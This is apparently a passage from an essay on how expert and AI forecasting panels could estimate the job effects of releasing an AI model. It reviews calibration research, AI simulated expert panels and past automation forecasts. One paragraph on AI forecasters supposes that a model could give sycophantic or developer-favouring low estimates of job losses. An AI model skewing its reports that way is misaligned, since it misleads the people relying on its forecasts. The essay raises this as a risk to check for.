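| Labour force participation | 62.6% (2025) | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 3.7% (2024) | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment, ages 20–24 | 6.0% (2024) | 9.5% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
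| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The unconditional growth forecasts are surprisingly ordinary, given that the forecasters mostly expected large advances in AI. In their written reasons, economists often mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

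The two labour indicators give quite different impressions of the rapid scenario. Unemployment of 6% in 2050 sounds mild, and the US has had worse in living memory. Participation of 55% would be far below anything since the 1960s, when many fewer women had paid jobs. Both forecasts can be right, because a bookkeeper who gives up looking for work leaves the labour force and no longer counts as unemployed. A company that asked only about unemployment might conclude that economists weren't very worried.

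The economists were also very unsure about participation in 2050 under rapid progress. Their 80% range ran from 45.5% to 61%, according to the summary accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The other groups' medians were similar, at 54% for AI experts, 54.6% for superforecasters and 57.7% for the public. AI experts differed more from economists on growth, expecting 5.3% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with the economists' 3.5%.

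Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 if progress is rapid. They subtracted the participation rate forecast conditional on rapid progress, 55.0%, from the rate forecast conditional on slow progress, 59.2%. In a relevant population of roughly 270 million people, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million, which they rounded down. They warn that the difference doesn't cleanly measure AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. For example, it might have had more investment to begin with.

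### Where the disagreement came from

Economists might disagree about AI's effects because they expect different technology, or because they expect the same technology to affect the economy differently. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about the technology. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, between these two sources of disagreement.

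Imagine building a large pile of possible values for participation in 2050. For each value, you first draw a scenario at random, in proportion to the economists' probabilities. You then draw an economist, giving more chance to those who thought that scenario likely. Finally you draw a value from the range which that economist considered plausible in that scenario. If *Y* is the value and *S* the scenario, a standard result says that

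Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

In words, the total variance is the average variance inside the scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' averages. Karger and colleagues split each half again, into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement between them. For labour force participation, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
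| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what AI would do to the labour market at a given level of ability. The results for growth and wealth were similar.

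The scenarios add little to the variance, partly because of how their contribution is calculated. A scenario with probability *p* that shifts the average by *d* points adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². With a 14% chance of rapid progress and a shift of roughly four points, that is about 1.9, out of a total variance of about 45 for 2050. The result depends little on the economists thinking rapid progress unlikely, since even a 50% chance would have raised the scenarios' contribution to only about 4.

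The 2050 figures are harder to interpret because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030, and forecasters had to imagine the next twenty years for themselves. Two economists who agreed about 2030 may have pictured very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. That may be one reason the share for disagreement within scenarios rises from 12% to 40%. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid one, so some disagreement about the pace of AI ends up in the wrong row. I would put more weight on the 2030 column, where the conclusion still holds comfortably.

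This suggests that telling a panel of economists exactly what a model can do would settle little of their disagreement. They would still differ about how fast firms adopt it and what happens to the staff, so the organisers should ask about each separately.

### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. People willing to spend eight hours on forecasts about AI may think differently from those who declined. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the organisers called "well-known", which included Nobel laureates. About 60% worked in Europe, although the questions were about the US economy.

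Karger and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to economists from underrepresented regions and levels of experience. The correction barely changed most results, but it lowered the 2050 participation forecast under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. The study's most striking forecast therefore depends on a weighting in which one economist could count almost 13 times as much as another. Both figures are well within the economists' range of uncertainty, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference.

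The survey may also have nudged people towards moderate answers. Past data appeared prominently next to each question, which the study describes as a possible influence. Participants also read that an earlier panel had given the moderate scenario 48%, and the economists' average was 47%.

The scenarios combine abilities that may not arrive together. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every customer service agent, and household robots can fix the plumbing while washing the dishes. The robots' abilities are irrelevant to an economist forecasting call-centre jobs. Some participants departed from the descriptions, but most of them did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. A panel on a single release could avoid the problem by describing only that model.

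The blog thinkingaides objects to the exercise, asking why the researchers collected beliefs about the future instead of policy ideas that experts and the public might agree on. The survey did ask about six policies and invited suggestions for others. But the objection partly applies to a company too, since a forecast of job losses is of little use to managers who don't know how they would respond.

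### The effect of one release

The effect of a release is the difference between what happens if the company releases the model now and what happens if it delays or restricts the model while rivals carry on. A company cannot learn this difference from a forecast of what AI in general will do to employment.

This is a counterfactual question, because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Karger and colleagues wrote policy questions that are a useful template. They asked forecasters for the participation rate if the US adopted none of six policies by the end of 2026, and again if it adopted exactly one. The median economist thought support for retraining would raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point.

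The organisers told participants to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy. A government that guarantees everyone a job has probably just seen unemployment soar. A forecaster who took that into account might predict high unemployment alongside the guarantee, and a reader might then blame the guarantee. Forecasts about a delayed release have the same problem, since a company that holds a model back has probably found something wrong with it. A panel could avoid this by asking experts to suppose that the company tosses a coin to decide whether to delay.

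If the company releases the model, the organisers can score the experts' forecasts for a release but not their forecasts for a delay, because the delay never happened. They have to judge the delay forecasts by how accurate the same experts are on questions whose outcomes are known.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has a million customer-service jobs, and a company is about to release a model that answers the phone. The company could instead wait a year, while rivals keep selling slightly weaker models. The panel forecasts how many of these jobs AI of this kind will have eliminated two years from now.

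| Step | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that AI can do | 50% | 48% |
| Share of that work where AI is cheaper | 80% | 80% |
| Share of that work at firms that adopt AI and keep it | 25% | 24% |
| Share of the saved hours that extra demand does not use up | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those hours that becomes fewer jobs in the country | 75% | 75% |
| Jobs lost, out of 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 55,296 |

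Each percentage applies to what is left after the step above, so the experts multiply down the column. For a release now, 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.06, or 60,000 jobs. This means the country has 6% fewer customer-service jobs than it would without this kind of AI. The release itself accounts for a loss of only 4,704 jobs, or about 0.5%, because most firms that would have bought this model would buy a rival's if it weren't released. The number of people who end up worse off is a separate question.

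The answer is very different if the company is far ahead of its rivals. Suppose that without this model AI could do only 30% of the work, and that firms that adopted it accounted for only 10% of the work where it was cheaper. Then 14,400 jobs would be lost even if the company waited, and the release would account for the other 45,600. A labour economist may not know how close the rivals are, so a panel needs someone who does.

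The effects of single releases can also add up to less than the effect of all of them together. Suppose five companies have equally good models, and holding back any one of them would save about 4,700 jobs. Holding back all five would save 60,000 jobs, not five times 4,700, or 23,500, because customers would have nowhere else to go. Each company could truthfully report that its own release has little effect on jobs. This is a good reason to ask the panel to estimate the effect of the technology as well, even though no company can prevent that effect alone.

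"While rivals carry on" is also an assumption. The superforecasters OpenAI consulted about GPT-4 expected a delay to reduce racing, and if rivals slowed down in response, waiting would save more jobs than the table shows. But a delay may only postpone the losses, so the two columns might be almost the same five years from now.

Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If every true percentage were a fifth higher than the one in the first column, the loss would be about 149,000 jobs, and if every one were a fifth lower, it would be under 20,000. Errors are unlikely to all point the same way, but a panel that reports "60,000" without a range is claiming far more than it knows. The estimate for the release is even more sensitive to error, because it depends on the small gaps between 50% and 48% and between 25% and 24%. If the experts changed the second column to 49% and 25%, the effect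 would drop from about 4,700 jobs to 1,200, and employment statistics would be unlikely to show which figure was right.

The steps in the forecast are easier to check than the total. Two years later, the company could find out how many firms had adopted voice AI, and so learn whether its experts had been wrong about adoption or about its effects.

### Which call centres?

Even the total depends on whose jobs the organisers count. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no previous quarter of the company's data, which go back to 2009.

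The Philippines, a major centre of the industry, seems to show the opposite. Its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also reports fast growth in overseas call centres, and quotes an economist who thinks AI is fuelling it.

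These figures can all be right. Jobs may disappear in rich countries, where Revelio Labs says the decline began, while some of the remaining work moves to Manila. The Philippine figure also includes business process work that may not involve answering phones. An expert who predicted that "call-centre employment" would fall in 2025 would have been right by the global count and wrong by the Philippine one. Unless the organisers choose a count beforehand, both sides of an argument about AI can claim that the figures support them.

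Neither count isolates the effect of AI. The Straits Times points out that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation, and that American proposals to discourage offshoring could weaken it for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison group gives a better idea of that effect. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while the other work kept growing. But AI affects other office jobs too, and something else may have changed at the same time.

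A forecast of total employment can miss harm to entry-level workers, because a firm can stop hiring trainees while keeping its experienced staff. The Straits Times cites a Stanford study of US payrolls in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. A panel worried about first jobs would do better to forecast how many people under 25 start work in customer service in a given year, and how that compares with similar office jobs.

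## Calibration, and which forecasters have it

Once the organisers of a panel have a clear question, they have to decide whom to ask. Knowing a lot about a subject is a different skill from knowing how sure to be, and many experts have only the first. An economist who studies entry-level jobs is the obvious person to ask how many people under 25 will start work in customer service next year, but may be too sure of the answer, or not sure enough.

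### What makes a forecast good

Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events they call 80% likely happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, imagine a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain in a city where it rains on half the days. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

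The Brier score measures overall accuracy, so it rewards both calibration and resolution. For a yes-or-no question, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an economist gives each of ten occupations a 95% chance of losing jobs next year, and eight of them do. Her Brier score is (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.1825. If she had said 80% each time, it would have been 0.16. Her overconfidence added 0.0225 to her score, which is the square of the gap between 95% and 80%. She still did better than someone who had no idea and said 50% each time, which would have scored 0.25.

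For a quantity, such as a number of jobs, organisers usually ask for a range that the expert is 90% sure contains the answer. The hit rate is the share of ranges that do contain the answer, so it should be 90% for these ranges. Width matters too, because a narrow range is more informative and anyone can achieve a high hit rate with very wide ones.

In this invented example, the economist and a generalist each give 90% ranges for ten employment figures. All distances are percentages of the true figure.

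| | Economist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the middle of each range to the truth | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 24, 27, 30, 36 |
| How far each range extends either side of its middle | 5 | 15 |
| Ranges that contain the truth | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| How far they would have to extend for 9 hits | 10 | 30 |

The economist and the generalist are equally overconfident, but the economist knows far more. If the organisers knew from earlier questions that her ranges tend to be half as wide as they should be, they could double the width. Nine out of ten ranges would then contain the truth, and they would still be narrower than the generalist's original ranges. The organisers could widen the generalist's ranges too, but that would not make the estimates themselves more accurate. Overconfidence is therefore easier to fix than ignorance, as long as the organisers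 have enough scored answers to measure it.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 IT professionals for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Half of the 40 questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the right answers, which made them more likely to contain those answers, but they were also narrower, which had the opposite effect. Overall, the experts were about as overconfident as the novices. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

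### Political experts against a simple rule

The best-known evidence against experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says Tetlock collected and scored forecasts over almost 20 years. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

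The experts Philip Tetlock studied barely beat a rule that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than a rule that predicts the recent past will continue. They were hardly more accurate in their own field. They were also overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that the events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

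The experts did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, so they did know something. Giving each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance is also harder to beat than it sounds, because all three were fairly plausible. The experts' scores therefore did not reflect their ability to rule out implausible outcomes, such as the US economy growing by 40% next year. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited Tetlock's book as a reason to doubt experts' warnings about leaving. Tetlock calls this a somewhat dangerous misreading in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

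Companies should be more worried that simple extrapolation beat the experts. Before paying economists to forecast hiring, the organisers should extend the trend from the last few years of hiring figures, record the result, and score it alongside the panel's forecasts. If the panel can't beat the extrapolation, the company has wasted its money. But extrapolation may do worse than usual when a new technology arrives, and it can't be used to compare a release now with a release in a year.

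Tetlock found one trait that separated better forecasters from worse ones, their style of thinking. "Foxes," who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, had better calibration and resolution than "hedgehogs," who apply one big idea to everything. But when Tetlock asked experts to give probabilities for many separate scenarios, such as the various ways Canada might or might not break up, the answers added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1, and the foxes' answers added up to 2.09. Foxes can apparently imagine a way for almost anything to happen. A panel that splits a social harm into detailed scenarios should therefore also ask for the overall probability, and find out why it differs from the scenarios' total.

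### Reputation is a poor guide

OpenAI chose its testers for GPT-4 by their research or industry experience, and most organisers would probably do the same. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether choosing experts this way finds people who give accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, with answers taken from sources such as unpublished experiments.

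The participants largely agreed about who would do well. The correlation between their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and people with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings had little to do with accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, where a negative number means that the highly rated people were more accurate. None of these correlations with error was statistically significant.

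Reputation may still be weakly linked to accuracy. In a group of 20, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to count as significant, so the workshops could easily have missed a weak link. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, and those for the final answers average about −0.2. If that is the true figure, reputation accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in accuracy, which is too little to help much in choosing a panel. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find good judges is to test them.

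*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Age, title and type of employer made no clear difference to how well they did. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who had not, so setting a minimum standard of expertise may be more useful than searching for the most eminent person.

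### Economists and epidemiologists

For a forecast about jobs, a company would want economists, some of whom have a long record it can check. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its participants how likely growth and inflation are to fall within various ranges. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 of the survey's forecasts, going back to 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but were right only 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Being right 23% of the time may still take some knowledge, since the survey offers many narrow ranges.

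Calibration also depends on how far ahead forecasters look. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares professional forecasters' squared errors from 1982 to 2022 with the variance they expected. A ratio of 1 would mean they had judged their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4, so a typical error was between 1.4 and 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range would contain the truth only about 59% to 76% of the time. The evidence of overconfidence is weaker for inflation than for growth. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, so the forecasters were slightly too cautious.

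The early months of COVID-19 are closer to the situation of a company with a new kind of model, because the experts knew a lot about earlier diseases and little about this one. In April 2020 Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, pandemic, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople for four forecasts for the end of the year. The experts included epidemiologists, clinicians and a large number of statisticians. Each person gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The hit rates were:

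| Forecast | Experts | Most numerate quarter of laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

The experts were badly overconfident but still did much better than everyone else, though their advantage varied by question. Their median forecast for UK deaths was 30,000, compared with 25,000 for the numerate laypeople, and both were far below the actual figure of 75,346. For infections, the experts' median was 4 million and the numerate laypeople's was 800,000, while the best estimate of the actual number is about 6.4 million. The experts' advantage was probably larger for infections because they knew that many infections never appear in the official count, whereas the death toll also depended on what governments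 and the public would do for the rest of the year. Labour economists may similarly have an advantage in forecasting how a job loss would show up in the statistics, but less of one in forecasting how quickly managers will buy the software.

Experts can do better as a group. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes five surveys of US experts between March and May 2020. In each survey, the 90% range from the experts' combined forecasts contained the eventual count of 336,802 deaths, although their central estimates were too low. The ranges had to be very wide to include that count. The mid-March range started at 6,000 deaths, which would not have helped anyone decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

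### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast world events for a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

Moore and colleagues explain that the project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. Trainees were warned about overconfidence and told to start their forecasts from how often similar events had happened.

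| | Right | Overconfidence (confidence minus share right) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, no training | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, with training | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mostly improved calibration, and working in teams mostly improved accuracy. The differences were small, but the training took each person only one hour, and its benefit lasted through a forecasting year of about nine months. Any company that runs a panel could offer it.

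Even these forecasters were overconfident when they felt certain. Forecasts made with 100% confidence came true 84% of the time, while those made with 95% came true 90%. An organiser should probably ask anyone who answers 0% or 100% to reconsider.

The project's most accurate members became known as superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a summary of how the best forecasters differed from the rest: they scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Their greater political knowledge makes it hard to credit their results to forecasting skill alone.

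### AI models as forecasters

AI models now compete closely with skilled human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. This is good evidence that models can forecast events a few months away, and a company could run hundreds of such forecasts for little money.

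A company could also ask a model to play a panel of experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave one model five roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence officer. In the full procedure, each simulated expert makes an estimate and explains it, a mediator summarises the answers anonymously, and the experts revise. Lorenz and Fritz tested the estimates against published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing one in a single round.

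The two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave estimates of missing benchmark scores that had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. This is impressive, but filling in a missing score between known ones is much easier than forecasting what a new technology will do to employment. On one benchmark, part of the correlation came from knowing that some types of task were harder than others.

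Like real experts, the simulated experts gave ranges that too often missed the true value. The ranges contained it in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated. Lorenz and Fritz also used the models to repeat a study in which human experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, the models' median was roughly half the human one, and the two models' estimates were further apart for later dates. Nobody yet knows which estimate for 2050 is right, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful with long-range estimates from either humans or models.

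A panel of five roles played by one model is also less diverse than it looks. In a repeat of a ransomware study, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 between models playing the same role. After the mediator's summary, the roles differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. In another test, replacing the expert roles with five identical "superforecasters" made little difference. A company that wants a second opinion from AI should therefore use another developer's model instead of giving its own model a different role.

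In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model play five experts planning Germany's energy transition to 2050. One covered public acceptance, consumer behaviour and labour. The transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, let anyone trace how the panel reached its conclusions. They don't establish that those conclusions are accurate, and Ross and Ross present the exercise as a proof of concept.

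A model has no obvious advantage in forecasting the effects of its own release. Its training data come from before anyone outside the company used it, so they contain nothing about which firms will adopt it or what those firms will do with the money they save. In the cybersecurity tests, most of the panel's accuracy came from learning which AI agents it was assessing. The panel would learn very little from the name of an unreleased model, so the company would have to supply test results, prices and sales plans.

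There is also a conflict of interest, because the company that trained the model wants to release it. Training could unintentionally bias the model's answers in the company's favour. A sycophantic model might also give a lower estimate of job losses if the question suggests that the company hopes for one.

The company could check for some of these problems by testing an older model whose training data ended before an earlier release. It would give the model only documents from before that release, ask what the effects would be, and compare the answers with what happened. Until somebody does this for social harms, a simulated panel is best used to find ambiguous questions and to challenge human forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz's panel exposed one such ambiguity in the ransomware study, where most of the simulated experts confused the average ransom that victims pay with the average over all successful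 attacks.

### Questions that take years to settle

Most of the good results above come from questions that were due to be answered within about a year. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and its forecasters could update their answers whenever there was news. A panel assessing an AI model before release has to forecast before anyone has used the model, and the effects may take five years to appear.

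According to CXO Advisory's notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, people who were good at short-term forecasts were also good at long-term ones, so skill may carry over to longer periods. But calibration may not carry over. The economists in the US survey were too cautious in forecasts less than a year ahead and too confident in forecasts one to two years ahead. If a company had tested them only on the shorter forecasts, it would have narrowed their ranges for the longer ones, which were already too narrow.

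Organisers should therefore test experts on questions that cover about the same length of time as the real forecast. For a five-year forecast, they could ask about five-year changes that have already happened, in occupations or countries the experts have not studied, to avoid waiting five years for the answers.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on topics where the specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues describe their study as limited by small samples, crude measures of expertise and a rushed schedule,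 so it shows little more than that long-range expertise is possible.

One plausible explanation is that building a nuclear weapon takes years and a lot of visible equipment, and specialists know what to look for. Entry-level hiring may have similar warning signs, such as a fall in advertised vacancies. The warning signs of a slow rise in loneliness are less clear.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a check that organisers can run before any outcome is known. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

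1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 1% chance each year becomes a 63.4% chance over a century, and people often underestimate how quickly such risks add up. An expert who thinks there is a 10% chance each year that graduate hiring will collapse should give about 41% for the next five years. If the expert instead says 12%, the organisers should ask why. The expert may have a good reason, such as thinking that nearly all of the danger is in the first year.

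Open Philanthropy found that older long-range forecasts were often too vague to score, so they do not help much. Work on AI risk has not filled the gap either. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) mention in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from domain experts, but they focus on catastrophic misuse and loss of control and exclude job losses.

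### Does knowing the field add anything?

Tetlock's experts struggled to forecast better than people from other fields. In the Good Judgment Project, people's self-rated expertise on a question had little to do with their accuracy or calibration. A company might conclude from this evidence that it should hire superforecasters instead of economists.

But these studies did not compare experts with uninformed people. Tetlock's outsiders were experts in other fields. Most of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers spent several hours a week reading the news and researching their questions, so they were using knowledge that specialists had published. When researchers compared experts with people who knew much less, as in the studies of COVID-19 and the IT industry, the experts' estimates were more accurate. Domain knowledge clearly helps, but forecasters may be able to get it from specialists'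 work.

Superforecasters still need someone to supply domain knowledge. A superforecaster who wants to know how voice AI will affect first jobs would start from what happened in similar cases, but would need a labour economist to say which cases are similar. The economist also knows which official figures would show a fall in the hiring of trainees. Without that help, the superforecaster might forecast the unemployment rate very accurately and still miss the harm. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, though not very good at forecasting.

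This is a strong reason to have economists on the panel, but not necessarily to prefer their probabilities. They could write a briefing for the superforecasters, who would then estimate the probabilities. That would work less well when the experts' knowledge is hard to write down. A psychiatrist who has treated fifty heavy chatbot users may notice things that no briefing would include. But that experience can also mislead, because the psychiatrist does not see people who use chatbots without trouble.

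It would be safer to ask both groups for numbers, give both the hour of training, and score them on the same questions. Sometimes the choice of group will hardly matter. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' and superforecasters' medians for US labour force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress were less than half a percentage point apart. A company that had asked only one group would have received almost the same answer, though both groups may be wrong.

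## How past forecasts of AI's social effects turned out

Some of researchers' predictions about AI's effects on society are now old enough to check. Only a few are good test cases, and several were too vague to score, but they roughly suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate what the technology could do and overestimate its early effects on jobs and elections.

### Seventy occupations and the 47% figure

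Frey and Osborne began the best-known forecast about AI and jobs, *The Future of Employment* (2013), by working with a group of machine learning researchers in Oxford to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They counted an occupation as automatable only if computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data. The group drew on a workshop at Oxford University and on job descriptions from O*NET, a US government database, and labelled only the occupations they were most confident about.

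Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations. They described each occupation by nine O*NET measures, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity. These stood for three things that computers were bad at: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and social work. The model gave each occupation a score *f*, which was higher the more the occupation resembled those the group had called automatable, and turned it into a probability:

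*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*f*)).

A score of 0 gives a 50% probability of automation, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was at least 70%. Those occupations employed 47% of American workers.

They tested the model by hiding half of the labels and checking whether it could recover them, which it did well. This showed only that the model could reproduce the group's opinions, so if the group was wrong about accountants, the model would be wrong about similar jobs too.

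Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, think the group was probably wrong to label accountants and auditors, whose O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and giving advice, as fully automatable. They suspect that the labellers knew little about some of the jobs, and that technology experts may be inclined to expect technology to have large effects. They also found that the share of workers in high-risk occupations depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. The share would have been about 64% with a cut-off of 50%, and about 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

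It is hard to say what would have proved the forecast wrong. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. An occupation that still exists in 2033 could be automated in 2043. But they also wrote that occupations with a high probability of automation were likely to be replaced relatively soon, so many readers understandably took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. Even an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes it as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47% over 20 years.

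### What happened to the high-risk jobs

A weaker test of the ratings is still possible by checking whether high-risk occupations did worse than others. Coelli and Borland checked this for the US from 2013 to 2018. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* compared jobs by automation risk in 21 countries. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, looked at 70 US occupations from 2019 to 2024.

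| Change in employment | High-risk occupations | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% (all other occupations) |
| 21 countries, about a decade | +6% | +18% (low-risk) |
| 70 US occupations, 2019–24 | −3% | +8% (low-risk) |

The high-risk group did worse in all three comparisons, so the ratings seem to contain some information. But in the two broader comparisons, employment in the high-risk group still grew. The third comparison is the least reliable, because the 70 occupations are not a representative sample and the averages give each occupation equal weight, regardless of its size. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51%, as the ratings would suggest, but employment of fashion and other human models rose by 131%. Without human models, the average fall in the high-risk group would have been about 6%.

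Coelli and Borland also tested whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities added anything to an older method, in which economists sort jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. The older method explained 8.2% of the variation in job growth between occupations, and adding the probabilities raised this to 8.4%. Office and sales jobs, which economists already classed as routine, had grown by only about 1%, while the other groups had grown by 11% or 12%. Tetlock's political experts had been less accurate than a similarly simple rule.

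The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its own ten-year projections, based on past trends and research into new technology. In an article, it took 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples of vulnerable jobs and compared their growth with projections made before the recent wave of AI.

| US employment, 2008–18 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
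| Freight and warehouse labourers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| The whole group | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projected total was very close, but partly by luck, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The projections would have been little help to a company worried about telemarketers. Still, the projected total was more accurate than a forecast that the group as a whole would shrink.

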